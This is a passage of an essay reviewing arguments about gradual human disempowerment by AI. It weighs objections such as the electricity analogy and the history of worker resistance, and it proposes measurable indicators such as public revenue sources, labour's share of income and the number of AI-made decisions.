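Another objection is that people have never had the control they are supposedly about to lose. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* notes that even a majority of voters in a liberal democracy cannot reliably make a particular company turn off a data centre. Researchers therefore need to measure how much influence people have now before they can show that AI is reducing it.

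Electricity is the best counterexample to the idea that dependence leads to disempowerment. Hardly any city could feed its people for long without it, and nobody has a realistic plan for giving it up. Yet democracies regulate power companies, and voters can remove governments that let the grid fail. Irreversible dependence is therefore compatible with self-government. The comparison fits well where people use AI as a tool and still make the decisions themselves. It is weaker where AI takes over roles such as advising ministers or deciding who gets a loan, because electricity has not replaced human judgment in this way.

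In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual decline treat people as spectators. They include the pressures that speed up AI's spread but leave out most of the resistance that could slow it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Europe or China might also restrict AI in ways the United States does not. Jedlička is right that a smooth, worldwide decline is unlikely. But the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that leverage.

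### What scenarios can establish and what to watch for

A scenario can show that its premises could all be true together and which of them its conclusion depends on, but not how likely they are. The argument for gradual disempowerment depends mostly on AI replacing nearly all human work and on governments failing to respond while they still need their citizens. If either premise is false, people could rely heavily on AI and still govern themselves.

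Some of these premises will become testable before the worst outcome could happen:

- **Public revenue.** Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. A shift towards taxes on AI companies, followed by cuts to schools and health care, would support their argument. If the money shifted and services held up, that would count against it.
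- **Labour's share of income.** A lasting fall well below 60 per cent in the United States would support Kulveit and colleagues' third premise. A stable share despite widespread use of AI would weaken it.
- **Attempts to go back.** If hospitals or companies that gave up AI recovered their old performance within months, the costs of reversal would look manageable. Repeated failures, even with money for retraining, would suggest lock-in.
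- **Decisions made by AI.** Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision. These figures would mean more alongside a count of how often people overrule AI systems.
- **Limits on profitable uses.** If voters wanted such limits and governments repeatedly failed to impose them, that would be evidence of lost influence. Limits that lasted despite heavy lobbying would be evidence that people still had it.
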